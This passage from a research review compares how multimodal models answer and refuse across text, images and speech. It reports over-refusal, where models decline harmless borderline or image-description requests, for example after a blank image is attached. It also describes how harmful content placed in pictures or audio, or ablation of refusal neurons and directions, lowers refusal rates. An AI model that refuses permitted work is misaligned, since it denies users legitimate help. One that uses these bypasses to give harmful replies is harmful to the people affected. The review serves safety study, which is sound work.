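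Cho and Park next added a vector to the model's internal state about three quarters of the way through the network. In the Answer Subspace, they pushed the state from its current letter towards the next one, such as from A to B. In the disagreement subspace, they pushed it from the average agreeing item towards the average disagreeing item. They measured each push in standard deviations of the normal variation in that subspace.

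A push of 40 standard deviations in the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of the answers. The same push in the disagreement subspace changed at most 5%, about as many as a push in random directions. In a 40-item check, the probe classified every item as a disagreement after the push in the disagreement subspace, but no answer changed. Being able to read information from a vector therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose an answer.

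The comparison exaggerates the difference because vectors vary much more in the Answer Subspace. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the knowledge items, one standard deviation was 7.24 units there and 0.84 in the disagreement subspace, so a push of 40 standard deviations was about 290 units in the Answer Subspace and 34 in the disagreement subspace. A push of similar size in the Answer Subspace (5 standard deviations, or 36 units) changed only 9% of the answers, compared with 1.5% for the disagreement subspace. The push in the disagreement subspace also faded from 40 to about 4 standard deviations by the later layers. The directions in the disagreement subspace appear to have little effect on the answer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the comparison suggests.

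#### Creating a disagreement

To create disagreement, Cho and Park took 60 items per model and task on which the audio and image answers agreed. They then either pushed the Answer Subspace for only one form or applied the same push to both. The table gives the percentage of items on which the answers differed afterward, listing the results for the one-form push first.

| Model and task | 5 SD | 10 SD | 20 SD | 40 SD |
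|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, knowledge | 0 / 8 | 2 / 18 | 50 / 30 | 98 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, spatial | 3 / 30 | 10 / 55 | 37 / 60 | 83 / 23 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, knowledge | 0 / 13 | 20 / 38 | 82 / 18 | 95 / 8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, spatial | 22 / 28 | 40 / 43 | 70 / 55 | 77 / 25 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, knowledge | 3 / 22 | 72 / 23 | 95 / 20 | 100 / 10 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, spatial | 10 / 33 | 87 / 33 | 100 / 7 | 100 / 7 |

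Cho and Park found that misaligned answer vectors can cause disagreement. Pushing one form by 40 standard deviations created disagreement on 77% to 100% of the items, compared with 5% to 25% when both forms were pushed.

The experiment's design almost guarantees this result. If two answers are the same, changing one makes them differ. The audio and image versions run separately, so a push to one can't affect the other, and the untouched answer never changed. The percentage for one form therefore mostly repeats the earlier finding that a large push changes the answer. It shows where an experimenter can change an answer, but not why two answers diverge without interference.

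Applying the same push of 40 standard deviations to both forms usually moved the audio and image answers to the same letter, so the models seem to represent the chosen answer in a common way by this stage, whatever the input was. In all six conditions, pushing both forms by 5 standard deviations created more disagreement than pushing one, so the same small push must often have changed one answer and left the other alone. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the knowledge items, a push of 10 standard deviations changed only 2% of the answers when applied to one form but created disagreement on 18% of the items when applied to both, so the other form's answers must have been much easier to change.

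Natural disagreements also look different from the artificial ones. The two vectors of a disagreeing item were typically 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations apart in the Answer Subspace, whereas a push of 2 standard deviations changed only 2% to 11% of the answers. This comparison is rough because the distances may come from a later layer than the pushes. At the layer of the pushes, disagreeing pairs were on average only 4% to 37% farther apart than agreeing pairs. Much of the natural separation may therefore develop later, which would fit the late margins in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*.

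#### Removing the answer subspace

Cho and Park also deleted each subspace instead of pushing the vector along it. Deleting the Answer Subspace changed the margin between the top two letters in five of six conditions, but deleting any one of the subspaces never changed more than 9 of 240 answers. The model must either hold the answer in other directions as well or rebuild it in later layers. Intervening in the Answer Subspace can therefore change the answer, but the model doesn't depend on that subspace at this point in the network.

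### Correlation and intervention

The most direct way to test whether the representation gap causes errors is to remove it and see whether the answers improve. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports a simple version of this test on Qwen2.5-Omni. Giving the speech vectors the same averages and standard deviations as the text vectors lowered accuracy on the reasoning questions from 62.3% to 46.8% when done at the input, and to 61.2% when done at the last layer. This counts against the idea that a fixed offset between speech and text causes the errors. But such a crude adjustment may damage useful information, so training the model to bring the forms together could still help.

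The evidence is correlational for the link between similar vectors and agreement in REST, the link between alignment and the accuracy gap in speech, and the separation of late answer margins. The signal that predicts disagreement in Cho and Park's study is also correlational, and pushing the model along the signal's directions had almost no effect.

Interventions support narrower conclusions. Large changes in the Answer Subspace can change an answer, and more concentrated attention can make a model slightly more decisive. Some interventions corrected natural errors on spoken questions, but this doesn't show what caused those errors. Xiang and colleagues used the typed question for their rotations and, in one of their models, for resizing.

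*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* also reports the effect of merging similar speech tokens inside Qwen2.5-Omni, which needs no typed version of the question. Depending on the test settings, merging corrected the answers to 26 of 178 or 99 of 233 reasoning questions that the model had solved only as text. But it must have spoiled many other answers, because overall accuracy rose by only 0.5 points in the first case and fell by 1.5 in the second. Merging changes both the vectors and their number, so it doesn't isolate a cause. A stronger test would start with items for which the model's answers naturally differ between forms, and restore agreement by changing one identified part of the model's state. It would do this without using vectors from the other form of the same item and without spoiling answers that already agree.

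## Do refusals that hold for text hold for images?

Vision-language models that refuse a typed harmful request usually also refuse the same words shown as an image, although some do so less often. They refuse much less reliably when only the picture reveals the harm, as when someone asks a neutral question about a photograph of something dangerous. Attaching a picture, even a blank one, also makes some models refuse harmless questions more often.

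### What the image replaces or adds

Studies of refusal use images in three ways, and only rendered requests give the model matched inputs:

- **Rendered request:** The model gets the same harmful request either as typed text or as rendered text.
- **Harmful picture:** The typed part is harmless, and a picture supplies the harmful part. A model may answer because it doesn't recognise what the picture shows.
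- **Added image:** The whole request stays in the text, and researchers attach an image to it. This isolates the effect of the image, but the image doesn't replace any text.

The measures differ too. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, while an attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. The two may not add up to 100%, because a model that misunderstands a picture may give a harmless answer without refusing.

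### Refusal rates in ten open models

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful requests. Each test combined a typed query with one of eight image conditions. The query was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question or a neutral question about the image. The image conditions were no image, a blank canvas, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of the harmful subject, and harmful text rendered in three styles. GPT-4o judged whether each reply refused or complied.

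The table gives refusal rates in percent. In the last two columns, the typed text is the neutral question, so all the harmful content is in the image.

| Model | Typed request, no image | Typed request, blank image | Typed request, harmful picture | Rendered text | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
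| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

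The comparison between typed requests without an image and rendered text is the closest to a matched one. On average, the models refused 92.6% of the typed requests and 87.5% of the rendered ones. Three models account for most of the drop. Refusal rates fell by 17.5 points for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, 13.3 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 11.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The rates for the other seven changed by 5 points or less, and one of these models, Gemma-4-31B, refused rendered text more often than typed requests.

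The true effect of rendering may be smaller than measured. Li and colleagues chose requests that models refuse reliably when typed, which favours text, as TokenSwap-Bench's selection of questions may. The neutral question also adds words that the typed version lacks. The scores include misread images, so a model that misread the text and answered something harmless would count as complying.

When the harmful content appeared only in a picture, the average refusal rate fell to 65.3%. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of these requests and its Thinking version refused 50.8%, although the two refused typed requests at nearly the same rate. The refusal rates don't show whether the Thinking version gave harmful replies more often or interpreted the pictures as harmless.

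#### Adding an image to a typed request

Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the typed harmful requests whatever image came with them. Li and colleagues single out two others as exceptions:

- **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful picture, but stayed at 90.9% with an ordinary photograph. The content of the picture therefore mattered more than its presence. In about half of the cases that changed from refusal to compliance, the model mentioned the picture before complying, so the picture may have changed how it interpreted the request.
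- **Qwen3-VL-2B** became stricter with any image. It refused 85.6% of the requests without one, 95.6% with a blank canvas and 99.3% with an ordinary photograph.

Other models' refusals also depended on the image. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 11.4 points when a harmful picture accompanied the typed request, and InternVL3.5-8B lost 10.5 points when an image of harmful text accompanied it.

### Refusing a harmless question because of the image

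The models made the opposite error, over-refusal, on the unrelated harmless questions. The ten models refused 1% to 6% of these questions without an image, 4% to 42% with a harmful picture attached, and 11% to 60% with harmful text rendered as an image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused the most with either kind of image.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model reads the harmful words in the image and then reacts as if the user had typed them. This explanation fits eight of the models, which refused more often with rendered text than with harmful pictures. Both versions of Qwen3.5-9B did the reverse. They refused 17.5% of the questions with a harmful picture and about 11% with rendered text.

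A model may also refuse to describe harmful writing. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested whether 18 models would describe images of written instructions, using 1,200 harmful instructions and a harmless counterpart for each. GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the harmful instructions and Llama 4 Scout 70.3%, while GPT-5 and Pixtral-12B each refused only 2.8%. Every model except Llama 4 Scout refused less than 2% of the harmless ones.

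Ren and colleagues count these refusals as over-refusal, because describing an image is a harmless task. They wanted a description that warns about the harmful content, and the best model, GPT-5-Nano, gave one for 12.9% of the images. But their scoring may exaggerate the number of unhelpful refusals, because it sorts every reply into direct answers or refusals. No model has more of the desired replies than refusals, so the judge may have counted some careful descriptions as refusals. This can't explain GPT-4.1's high refusal rate, because only 0.2% of its replies were of the desired kind. The published results also compare only harmful images with harmless ones, so they can't show whether the same models would be more willing to summarise the harmful instructions as typed text.

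### How a blank image can cause refusals

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, gave four commercial models typed requests, once alone and once with a blank white image. Each test used the same image file for every request, so the image contained no information about any particular request.

The test used 100 neutral requests, 100 borderline ones that sound harmful but aren't, and 100 harmful ones. The table gives percentage refusal rates for the harmless requests and attack success rates for the harmful ones, first without the canvas and then with it.

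| Model | Refusals, neutral | Refusals, borderline | Attack success, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 51 more of the 100 borderline requests when they came with a blank image, but no more of the neutral ones. The blank image seems to make models refuse at a lower level of apparent risk. This would also explain why it hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B in the ten-model comparison. That model already refused 97.0% of the plainly harmful requests, which left little room for an increase, and the image raised the rate to 98.5%. On borderline requests, Zhang and colleagues measured an increase of about 30 points for the same model.

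#### Ruling out other explanations

The 100 borderline requests came from only two of the source's ten categories, deception and harassment. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 30 requests from each category. They report that the effect was spread across topics and was larger than the original test had shown. They also collected both versions of each comparison in the same run, so that changes between runs would not affect the result.

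A line drawing had a similar effect to the blank canvas. With the drawing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 58% of the borderline requests, GPT-4o-mini 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 63%. Telling the models to ignore the image reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 percentage points.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, the instruction to ignore the image raised refusals from 14% to 47%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues tested the model without an image. A plain instruction to respond to the text raised refusals from 14% to 24%, and mentioning an attached file raised them to 40%. Changing "file" to "image" made no difference. So mentioning an attachment made this model refuse more often, whether or not there was one.

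Zhang and colleagues tested whether an image raises refusals only because it makes the input longer. They padded the requests to Qwen3-VL-8B with irrelevant text that used about as many tokens as the canvas. The model refused 47% to 54% of the padded requests, compared with 54% without padding. With canvases of the same token lengths, it refused 73% to 86%.

The models' refusal rates depended on which uninformative image the user attached. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size, and Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large blank canvas than with a small one. Some companies may want models to be more careful with images, since users might attach them to risky requests more often. The study can't test that possibility, but such a policy shouldn't depend on the color or size of an uninformative image.

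#### Is it the model or the service around it?

A commercial model runs behind its provider's software, which could apply a stricter filter when a request includes an image. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model, which they ran both through Amazon's Bedrock service and on their own server. Refusal rates differed by at most 3 points between the two, and the blank canvas raised refusals by 7 points on both.

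This control covers one model and one provider, and the effect on Gemma was small. Nobody can download Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat the test, so a filter could still contribute to its 51-point increase. The results from Qwen3-VL-8B are better evidence that a model itself can produce the effect. Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own server with no filter, and the canvas raised refusals of borderline requests by 32, 28 and 29 points in three runs.

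Other open models behaved differently. Adding the blank image did not significantly change how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B or Pixtral-12B refused borderline requests. On harmful requests, it raised the success rate of attacks on Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%. Across three generations of Qwen models, borderline refusals rose by 8 points in the oldest, 1 point in the next and 28 points in the newest, and only the last increase was significant. Knowing a model's family or that it has open weights is therefore not enough to predict how a blank image will affect it.

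#### Weighing the cost

For three of the commercial models, the canvas prevented some harmful replies but caused more unnecessary refusals. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful requests among sensitive-sounding ones. Attaching the canvas would be worthwhile only if one harmful reply is at least

$$k^* = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\text{increase in unnecessary refusals}}{\text{decrease in harmful replies}}$$

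times as bad as one unnecessary refusal. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second fraction is 51/18, or about 2.8. If one in ten of the sensitive-sounding requests were harmful, $k^*$ would be about 25. A developer might accept that ratio for very dangerous requests, but hardly for mild ones.

### Eight commercial models over two generations

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. Professional red teamers, who try to provoke harmful replies, wrote 363 requests, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Human annotators rated how harmful every reply was and marked generic refusals that didn't engage with the request.

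Most pairs aren't matched inputs. In 211 pairs, a harmless image accompanied harmful text, and in 63, a harmful image accompanied harmless text. Only 89 pairs had text inside the image.

Ford and colleagues analysed the refusals with a regression whose baseline is GPT-4o with an image. The coefficient for typed requests, −2.03, therefore applies only to GPT-4o. For any other model $m$, one has to add the interaction, which is the difference between that model's response to typing and GPT-4o's:

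$$\text{effect of typing}_m = -2.03 + \text{interaction}_m.$$

For GPT-5, the interaction is 2.87 in log-odds, so the effect is 0.84. The odds of a refusal were therefore about 2.3 times ($e^{0.84}$) as high for typed requests as for those with an image. The table gives the same calculation for all eight models, with the share of ratings that marked a generic refusal.

| Model | Effect of typing (log-odds) | Refusal odds, typed relative to image | Refusal ratings |
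|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.03 | 0.13 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 2.3 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.09 | 0.34 | 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | −0.78 | 0.46 | 2.1% |
| Pixtral Large | −1.52 | 0.22 | 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 1.06 | 2.9 | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 0.71 | 2.0 | 40% |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both Pixtral models refused typed requests less often than requests with images. GPT-5 and both Qwen models refused typed requests more often, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed almost no difference. Ford and colleagues instead conclude that typing raised refusals for most models, including Pixtral 12B and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They appear to have read the interaction terms alone, without adding GPT-4o's coefficient.

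The results for models that rarely refused are uncertain. GPT-5 received only 33 refusal ratings, and since each reply was rated 12 times, those 33 could all come from just three replies. The differences for GPT-4o and the two Qwen models are much better supported.

A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model usually complies. Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harmfulness to high refusal rates, but their counts show that GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused more often than the Claude models did. For each Claude model, more than three quarters of the ratings were for harmless replies that were not generic refusals.

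For most of the newer models, harmful replies were about as common with images as with typed text. The attack success rate was 27% with images and 26% with typed text for GPT-5, 19% and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 35% and 33% for Qwen Omni. Pixtral Large gave harmful replies less often with images (50%) than with typed text (60%). The figures for the older models are less reliable because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. For GPT-4o, the main text reports 6.7% with images and 4.3% with typed text, while the appendix reports 9% and 30%.

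### The refusal direction

When a model is about to refuse, its internal vectors differ in a consistent way from those that lead to an ordinary answer. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls refusal in text-only language models. Researchers estimate this refusal direction by averaging a model's vectors over harmful requests that it refuses and over harmless requests, then subtracting one average from the other:

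$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\mathbf{h}_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{h}_\ell(x),$$

where $H$ is the set of refused requests, $B$ the set of harmless ones, and $\mathbf{h}_\ell(x)$ the vector for input $x$ at layer $\ell$. Adding $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ to the vectors of a harmless request makes a refusal more likely.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to examine why models overlook harm in images. It pairs each of 300 images with two typed queries. One states the harmful content in words, while the other uses harmless wording and relies on the image to convey the harm.

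In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions lay close together along a reference axis for meaning but far apart along the refusal axis. Explicit harmful words moved the input towards refusal, while an input that paired a harmful image with harmless wording stayed much closer to an ordinary request. This fits the low refusal rates for harmful pictures in the ten-model comparison.

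The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of modality, because both versions included the same image and only the typed words changed. Closeness along one axis also doesn't prove that the model extracted the same meaning from both, since an input whose image the model had misunderstood could have the same position on that axis.

#### Not noticing the danger, or not reacting to it

Xiao and colleagues also read 200 unsafe replies by Qwen3-VL-8B to requests with harmless text. In 37% of them, the reply ignored the risky part of the image, and in the other 63%, the model responded to that part but raised no safety concern. Most of these failures therefore resemble those of models that correctly transcribe a question and then answer it wrongly. However, a reply that doesn't mention an object doesn't prove that the model failed to see it.

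The group reports that in a pilot test, the model's replies were safe 98.3% of the time when words conveyed the harm, but only 53.3% when the image did. The lower figure equals Qwen3-VL-8B's score on SIUO, a test in which the text and image are each harmless but dangerous in combination. If the figure comes from that test, part of the gap reflects the difficulty of recognizing the danger.

Attention measurements suggest the same conclusion but are hard to compare. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text, while image tokens with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention on the image. An image usually has many more tokens than a short request, so each token would receive a smaller share even if the model spread its attention evenly. Xiao and colleagues also compared text requests that the models refused with image requests that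 the models failed to refuse. Including refused image requests would show whether low attention goes with failure to refuse.

### Are there separate neurons for harmful images?

Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that cause refusals, treating each number that a layer's components compute as a neuron. They started with about a million candidates per model and narrowed them down in three steps:

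1. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests that the model had refused from safe ones that it had answered, and kept the roughly 2,000 neurons that separated these cases best.
2. They replaced a neuron's value with its average over safe requests and measured how far the probability of starting a refusal fell. To count as a safety neuron, it had to lower this probability significantly more than 300 control neurons did.
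3. They fixed the neurons they had found at their safe averages and searched again, up to three rounds in total. Other neurons can take over when one stops working, so a single search would miss these backups.

The score in the second step was

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average fall in refusal probability for neuron $n$, and the other two terms are the mean and standard deviation for the control neurons.

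For typed requests, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, 88 on average. Disabling them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points on held-out requests from the same sources and by 2 to 21 points on a separate test. For harmful pictures with a neutral question, the search found at most nine neurons per model and none in two models. Disabling these lowered refusals by up to 40 points on similar pictures but hardly changed refusals on pictures from other sources.

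Disabling the neurons found with text also lowered the refusal rate for neutral questions paired with harmful pictures, by an average of 20 percentage points. These models therefore seem to rely partly on the same neurons to refuse harmful pictures as to refuse harmful text.

Li and colleagues conclude that the text neurons are the main pathway to refusal. Their comparison is biased towards this conclusion, because they disabled up to 130 neurons for text and no more than nine for images. Some of the effect is also superficial. In several models, disabling the text neurons mostly removed standard refusal phrases, and the models often still refused in other words.

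#### How many directions does refusal take?

Li and colleagues also looked for directions that separate harmful from safe inputs. They removed the best 1, 5, 50 or more of these from the model's vectors and compared the effect with removing random directions. They conclude that refusing text depends on about five directions, while refusing images depends on at least 50. The table shows changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points.

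| Directions removed | Text: best | Text: random | Images: best | Images: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

These figures don't support the conclusion well. For images, removing the single best direction lowered refusals by 25 points more than removing a random one. With 50 directions, the difference was 28 points, so the other 49 added little beyond the general damage that any removal causes. For text, even 100 directions lowered refusals by only 7 points, whereas disabling the text neurons lowered them by 21 on held-out requests. The direction method therefore seems to have missed most of what controls refusal of text. The neuron results are better evidence of a difference between text and images, although they too cover only the methods and layers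 that the group tested.

### Carrying refusal over from text to images

If harmful words trigger refusals but harmful images often don't, one possible remedy is to add the missing signal to the model's vectors. Xiao and colleagues call their version safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT).

They subtract the average vector for harmful image requests that the model fails to refuse from the average for harmful typed requests that it does refuse. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. Adding the direction with the strongest effect would also make the model refuse many harmless requests. They therefore choose the candidate with the largest difference between its two effects:

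$$G = \Delta_{\text{risky}} - \Delta_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the increase in a score for the model's tendency to refuse. The best candidates came from layers just before those in which refusal itself takes shape.

Training then adjusts the chosen direction without changing the model's parameters. It penalises any loss of effect on risky requests and any change to the internal vectors or output for harmless ones. Training takes about half an hour on four graphics processors, and using the trained direction hardly slows the model down.

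The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies before and after SRT.

| Test | Source of the harm | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO | Combination of harmless text and image | 46.7 → 19.8 | 68.9 → 23.4 |
| VLSBench | Picture | 34.1 → 1.5 | 69.4 → 3.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Picture with harmful keywords | 43.1 → 23.1 | 68.7 → 20.1 |
| FigStep | Rendered text | 28.6 → 8.2 | 31.8 → 1.0 |

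Xiao and colleagues took their 300 risky training examples from VLSBench, which could partly explain the large gains on that benchmark. When they trained on SIUO instead, the rate of unsafe replies on VLSBench was still only 3.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.7% for Gemma, so the method doesn't depend on examples from VLSBench.

These results don't seem to come from the model refusing everything. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. Its scores on two tests of general ability, MME and L-Bench, fell by about 1% or less. A third test, MM-Vet, isn't an independent check because all 217 of its questions were the harmless examples in training.

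None of these ability tests focuses on harmless requests that sound risky. Adding a blank image made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse such requests far more often but hardly changed how often it refused neutral ones. If SRT has a similar side effect, a general test could easily miss it. Testing SRT on these risky-sounding requests, with and without images, would show whether it adds to the over-refusal.

The choice of remedy also depends on whether a model already refuses too little or too much when given images. ShiftDC, an earlier method that Xiao and colleagues included for comparison, assumes that images weaken refusals. It estimates how adding an image shifts the model's vectors and removes the safety-related part of that shift. With ShiftDC, Qwen3-VL-8B gave more unsafe replies on five of eight measures, and on one of them the rate rose from 56.7% to 86.5%. This may be because images make this model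 stricter, as the blank-canvas results suggest, so removing their influence also removes some of its caution.

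## Do refusals that hold for text hold for speech?

OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4o refused spoken harmful requests about as reliably as typed ones. A 2026 study of two open models reports that they were less safe with speech, but it doesn't define its measure well enough to show by how much. Research on the internals of speech models suggests that they refuse spoken requests largely through mechanisms inherited from a text model.

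### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report published with the model, compares GPT-4o's replies to typed requests with its replies to the same requests in synthetic speech. A program scored the text of every reply. GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time with text and 93% with speech. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time with text and 82% with speech. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained for text carried over to audio.

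An appendix gives higher scores for measures with the same names. For avoiding unsafe replies, the scores are 99% with text and 100% with speech. For avoiding over-refusal, they are 89% with text and 91% with speech. The card doesn't explain why these scores are higher. In both sets of scores, text and speech are within two points of each other on each measure.

Even so, with scores of 95% and 93%, the two forms could have led to different outcomes on 2% to 12% of the requests. OpenAI also warns that synthetic speech may not represent real conversations, which have background noise and overlapping voices. It mentions anecdotal evidence that safeguards were less reliable with poor-quality audio.

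OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models that the company introduced in July 2026. It compares them with OpenAI's older voice models, not with typed requests, so it can't show whether GPT-Live-1 would treat the same request differently in writing. On synthetic spoken requests about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safety and its predecessor 0.63. On self-harm, the scores were 0.98 and 0.72. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of requests, because OpenAI concentrated on areas where it expected the older models to do badly. The new models could also hand complex work to OpenAI's other models during the tests, so some safe replies may reflect another model's training.

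### Why mishearing matters

As with misread pictures, a model that mishears a harmful request may give an irrelevant but harmless reply. Suppose that a model receives 100 harmful requests in each form, with these results:

| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 80 | 49 |
| Gives a harmful reply | 20 | 21 |
| Mishears and gives an irrelevant reply | 0 | 30 |

Among the 70 spoken requests that the model understood, 30% led to a harmful reply, compared with 20% of text requests. Over all spoken requests the share is only 21%, which makes speech look about as safe as text. The refusal rate over all requests instead makes speech look worse than it is. It falls from 80% for text to 49% for speech, but only to 70% for the spoken requests that the model understood.

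Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. They gave Phi-4 Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio 1,400 harmful requests, both as text and as speech in a single synthetic voice. A separate language model judged whether each reply showed that the tested model had understood the request, and only replies that did counted towards the safety scores. The judge sorted these into refusals, harmless replies, risky replies with warnings, and plainly harmful replies. The researchers counted the last two categories as unsafe.

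Phi-4 refused 50.0% of the requests it understood, gave harmless replies to 39.6% and gave unsafe replies to 9.9%. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 46.2%, 41.9% and 11.4%. The published breakdown doesn't give separate rates for typed requests.

The comprehension check is useful but can't catch every misunderstanding. Its instructions count a refusal as evidence of understanding if it relates to the request, but a stock phrase such as "I can't assist with that" is weak evidence of what the model heard. A model could also understand some requests in one form but not the other. Comparing only the requests it understood in both forms would avoid this second problem.

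#### How large is the difference?

Aloufi and colleagues measure the change from text to speech with "cross-modal safety inconsistency", which they describe as the relative loss of safety performance. It was about 22% for Phi-4 and 31% for Qwen2-Audio. They give no formula, so these figures could mean very different things. If the rates above are for speech, a 31% relative increase in unsafe replies would mean that Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from about 8.7% with text to 11.4% with speech, while a 31% relative decrease in refusals would mean that its refusal rate fell from about 67% to 46%.

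The automated judge adds more uncertainty. One of the researchers labelled 50 replies from the safety test without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on comprehension 96% of the time but on the safety category only 68%. The reported agreement of 85% is an average that includes easier judgments, so it overstates agreement on the safety category.

#### Harmful and toxic replies

Aloufi and colleagues also compared the toxicity of unsafe replies, meaning how offensive their language was. Phi-4's replies tended to be more toxic when the request was spoken, and Qwen2-Audio's when it was written. The researchers describe the differences as small but don't give figures.

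Toxicity is a poor measure of harmfulness, because dangerous instructions can be polite. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe replies to 21.4% of the drug-related requests it understood, more than in any other category, but their toxicity score was only 0.20. For hate speech, it gave unsafe replies to 12.2%, with a toxicity score of 26.90. So Qwen2-Audio could use milder language in response to speech than to text and still be less safe.

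Aloufi and colleagues suggest that the two models differ because they connect their audio encoders to the language model in different ways. But their language models and training also differ, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the connection.

### The same words in different voices

Unlike typed text, speech can be used to test whether a model refuses the same words in one voice but not another. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 synthetic English voices based on speakers from many countries, along with three standard voices, and found no variation in refusals across the voices.

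Aloufi and colleagues found that how unsafe the replies were varied with the speaker's accent. The largest differences were between African accents and English or American ones for Phi-4, and between Indian accents and American or Australian ones for Qwen2-Audio. An unfamiliar accent may make a request harder to understand, so these differences don't prove that the models apply a different safety standard to each group.

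The speaker's voice can also affect how often models refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026), a test of 12 audio models, changed the voice while keeping the words and background sound fixed. MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% of harmless requests in a male voice and 41.7% in a female one. For Qwen3-Omni, the rates were 49.8% and 41.8%. Changes in emotion and speed had mixed effects, and the paper found no consistent pattern across models.

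### When background sound changes the meaning

The main part of AOR-Bench tests whether a model recognizes that background sound makes an alarming sentence harmless. The benchmark has 50 background scenes in six settings, including farming, cooking, emergencies and sport. Each scene comes with 10 spoken requests that sound harmful alone but make sense in that setting. These 500 core recordings, plus versions with different voices, make 3,000 in total.

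In AOR-Bench, the background sound changes the meaning of the request, so recordings with and without it are not matched inputs. The benchmark also has no typed versions of the requests. So it measures how well models use sound in deciding whether to refuse, but it can't show whether they treat text and speech differently.

The models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings. Comparing these rates with refusals of the same speech without the background is more informative. Yang and colleagues publish the over-refusal rate $O$ and a combined score $S$, the harmonic mean of $1-O$ and the refusal rate $T$ for speech alone. From these,

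$$T = \frac{S(1-O)}{2(1-O)-S}.$$

The table gives the resulting refusal rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Speech alone | With harmless background |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90.4 | 30.0 |
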